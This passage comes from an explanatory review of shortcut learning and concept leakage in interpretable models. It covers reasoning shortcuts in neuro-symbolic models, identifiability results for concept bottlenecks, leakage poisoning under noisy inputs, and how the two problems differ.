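Only the classifier combining words and phenomena transferred with higher accuracy than the words-only classifier, although Qu and colleagues conclude that the phenomena-only classifier also transferred better. The phenomena-only classifier got 11 fewer reviews right than the words-only one, and its F1 score was higher because it flagged far more reviews. The combined classifier got 19 more right than the words-only one, which is modest evidence that the phenomena add something useful.

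It is less certain that the scores measure the phenomena. The probability of a whole review is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it depends heavily on the review's length and on how ordinary its wording is, whatever the prompt. The nine scores may pass this information to the classifier, much as scores for random phrases passed on information about birds. Testing scores from nine prompts about unrelated properties would help settle this.

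Changing the city also leaves another possible shortcut in place. In both datasets, travellers wrote the genuine reviews and crowd workers wrote the fakes. A habit that crowd workers picked up from their instructions would predict the label equally well in all four cities, but might not help detect fakes written by a hotel's own staff.

Another experiment shows that a plausible rule can reduce accuracy. Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, classified 66.9% of the Chicago reviews correctly without help. Given phenomena derived from the predictive words, it reached 69.6%, although those words came from the same reviews. Given phenomena from its own general knowledge of deception, it fell to 59.9%.

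### Right answers from wrong concepts

The marker and "Chicago" at least mean what their names suggest, but in a reasoning shortcut, a model predicts the right labels from concepts that have acquired the wrong meanings. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this problem in neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network predicts concepts and a logical rule turns them into a label. People often supply the rule, but the concepts usually have no annotations.

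They give the example of a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. This is the OR task again, with "pedestrian" as c1 and "red light" as c2. The following concept values produce the right decision every time:

| Pedestrian | Red light | Correct action | Model's "pedestrian" | Model's "red light" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | go | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | stop | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | stop | 0 | 1 |
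| 1 | 1 | stop | 0 | 1 |

The model uses "red light" for anything that requires stopping. No accuracy test on this task can detect the mistake. It becomes dangerous if a new rule lets emergency vehicles pass a red light when no pedestrian is in the road, because the model would then send them towards pedestrians.

The labels determine little, since 27 solutions get every label right and only one of them has the intended meanings. The first row must produce two zeros, because any other pair would stop the car. Each of the other three rows can produce any of the three pairs that contain a 1, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 solutions.

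According to Marconato and colleagues, whether a model can avoid reasoning shortcuts depends on the rule, the coverage of the training data, the kinds of network it can learn and the loss. The driving example illustrates several of these factors:

- **Concept annotations.** If the training data include the true concepts for images with a pedestrian and no red light, the second row has only one solution and 9 possibilities remain. Annotating the other two rows as well leaves only the intended one.
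- **A second task.** Suppose the model also learns to drive an emergency vehicle that must stop only for pedestrians, and reads the two concepts in the same way for both vehicles. Four possibilities remain. "Pedestrian" now has the right value in every row, and "red light" can be wrong only when a pedestrian is present.
- **Coverage.** If no training image contains both a pedestrian and a red light, the last row could produce any of four pairs, and the number of possibilities rises to 36.

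### When the model also learns the rule

A concept bottleneck model normally learns its label predictor, which allows more shortcuts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to this case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They accept a model that reorders the concepts or swaps 0 and 1, provided that the label predictor undoes the change. Even so, their counting method gives 208 shortcuts for the OR task when the model learns the rule, compared with 26 when the rule is fixed.

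They prove that if this count is zero, every model that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended concepts and rule, up to these harmless changes. The theorem assumes that the input determines the true concepts and that the true concepts determine the label. It also assumes that spreading probability over two sets of concept values that imply different labels never makes the label predictor more confident than it would be with one of them.

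Some tasks meet the condition without any concept annotations. Suppose a model sees two handwritten digits and learns to predict their sum, using the same network to read each digit and a fixed rule for addition. Two 3s must add up to 6, so the network has to read each one as 3, and the same holds for every other digit. But if the label gives only whether the sum is odd or even, the network can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still predict every label correctly.

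The experimental results are consistent with this analysis. A concept bottleneck model trained without concept annotations had a concept F1 score of 0.99 when predicting sums, but only 0.09 when predicting whether sums were odd or even. A model given the correct rule for odd and even sums still scored only 0.43 on concepts, despite a label score of 0.99.

Bortolotti and colleagues then removed from the training data every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. In the remaining pairs, the sum was odd only when an odd digit came before an even one. A model could therefore learn to subtract the second digit's parity from the first digit's, which gives the wrong result on the missing pairs. The table shows label F1 scores for a concept bottleneck model with different kinds of supervision. Supervising the rule means training the label predictor on true concepts and their labels.

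| Supervision in addition to labels | Familiar pairs | Missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Concepts and rule | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Full concept supervision can make a model read every digit correctly, but it cannot ensure that the label predictor uses them correctly. If two concepts always occur together in the training data, the predictor can rely on either. A concept model can therefore have accurate, leak-free concepts and still fail when conditions change. Even with both kinds of supervision, the learned rule scored only 0.69 on the missing pairs when given the true digits, and the score varied widely between runs.

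In a separate test on odd and even sums, three less demanding remedies did not make the concepts or the rule more accurate. The first required the concepts to reconstruct the image, and the second spread predictions evenly over the possible concept values. The third was contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. Contrastive learning did stop the model from merging different digits into one concept.

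### Leaky models when conditions change

Leakage can make a change in conditions more damaging if the leaked information remains after the concepts are corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by adding black and white specks to the bird photographs and then correcting the concepts. Corrections should help because a person can often still recognise a black wing in a noisy photograph.

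The table compares three designs. A post-hoc bottleneck takes a network that has already learned the task and converts it by finding a direction in its features for each concept. The third design adds a side channel to the post-hoc bottleneck.

| Model | Clean, no corrections | Noisy, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint concept bottleneck | 71.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
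| Post-hoc bottleneck | 69.0% | 3.8% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc with side channel | 71.8% | 4.3% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

The side channel improved the post-hoc model slightly on clean photographs but lowered its score by more than 33 points on noisy ones once all the concepts had been corrected. In either of the other models, correcting a concept replaces its value with a constant, so after a person has corrected all the concepts, nothing from the noisy photograph reaches the label predictor. The side channel, however, keeps passing on corrupted information. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. It is a serious problem for the defence of benign leakage, which depends on the extra information remaining after a correction.

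The joint model could also leak information through its soft values, yet it recovered completely. This suggests the damage depends less on how much information leaks than on whether a correction removes it.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a model that reduces the extra information when its prediction of a concept is uncertain. It represents each concept by a fixed vector plus a part computed from the image, which it multiplies by 1 − H(p), where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H is its entropy in bits. The model keeps 92% of the image-specific part when p is 0.99 and none when p is 0.5. On noisy photographs of animals, with only a tenth of the concepts available, its accuracy with corrected concepts was up to 48 points higher than a concept embedding model's.

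Adding noise tests whether a model can cope with damaged input, but it does not directly test for shortcuts, so the researchers also used the birds on misleading backgrounds. Their model was the most accurate on the new backgrounds when the set of concepts was incomplete, but three other designs did better with a complete set, before any corrections. The researchers suggest that representing a concept the same way in every image keeps out information about the background. Two of the three designs fit that explanation, but the third, a hybrid with a side channel, does not.

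The uncertainty rule may also be a poor defence against shortcuts in general. A sharp photograph of a bird in front of the wrong forest may not make the model uncertain about the bird's wings, so the model could still rely on the background.

### Whether leakage is a kind of shortcut

Makonnen and colleagues call leakage an instance of shortcut learning, while Kalampalikis and colleagues describe it as tied to reasoning shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 position paper treats leakage and shortcuts as separate problems. The disagreement is partly about definitions, as these cases show:

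| Feature | More label information than its concept has | Fails when conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| "Metal marker", correctly detected | No | Yes, if the hospitals change their markers |
| c1 in the OR task, also encoding c2 | Yes | No, as long as the OR rule holds |
| "Black wing", also encoding the background | Yes | Yes, on a new background |
| "Pedestrian" and "red light" with their meanings swapped | No, if both are equally common | Yes, under a rule that treats them differently |

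Leakage counts as a shortcut if the term means any route to the label that is easier than the intended one, but the leak in the second row does not count if the term means a cue that fails when conditions change.

Whether a reasoning shortcut counts as leakage depends on how leakage is measured. In the driving example, the model's "red light" contains the whole label, so it has more label information than the true concept. But Kalampalikis and colleagues measure surplus accuracy, which is zero here because the true concepts already allow 100% accuracy. The conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues is also zero, as in the OR example with both concepts.

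Keeping the two problems apart is more useful in practice because they require different evidence. Researchers can detect a leak with data from a single source if they have the true concept values. Those values would not expose the metal marker. To find it, researchers need either data from another hospital or someone who knows how the clinic makes its x-rays.

Reducing leakage can nevertheless make shortcuts easier to find. A radiographer who reads the feature "a metal marker is visible in the corner" can object to it at once, but has no reason to object to "bone spur" if that feature's value also encodes whether the marker is present.
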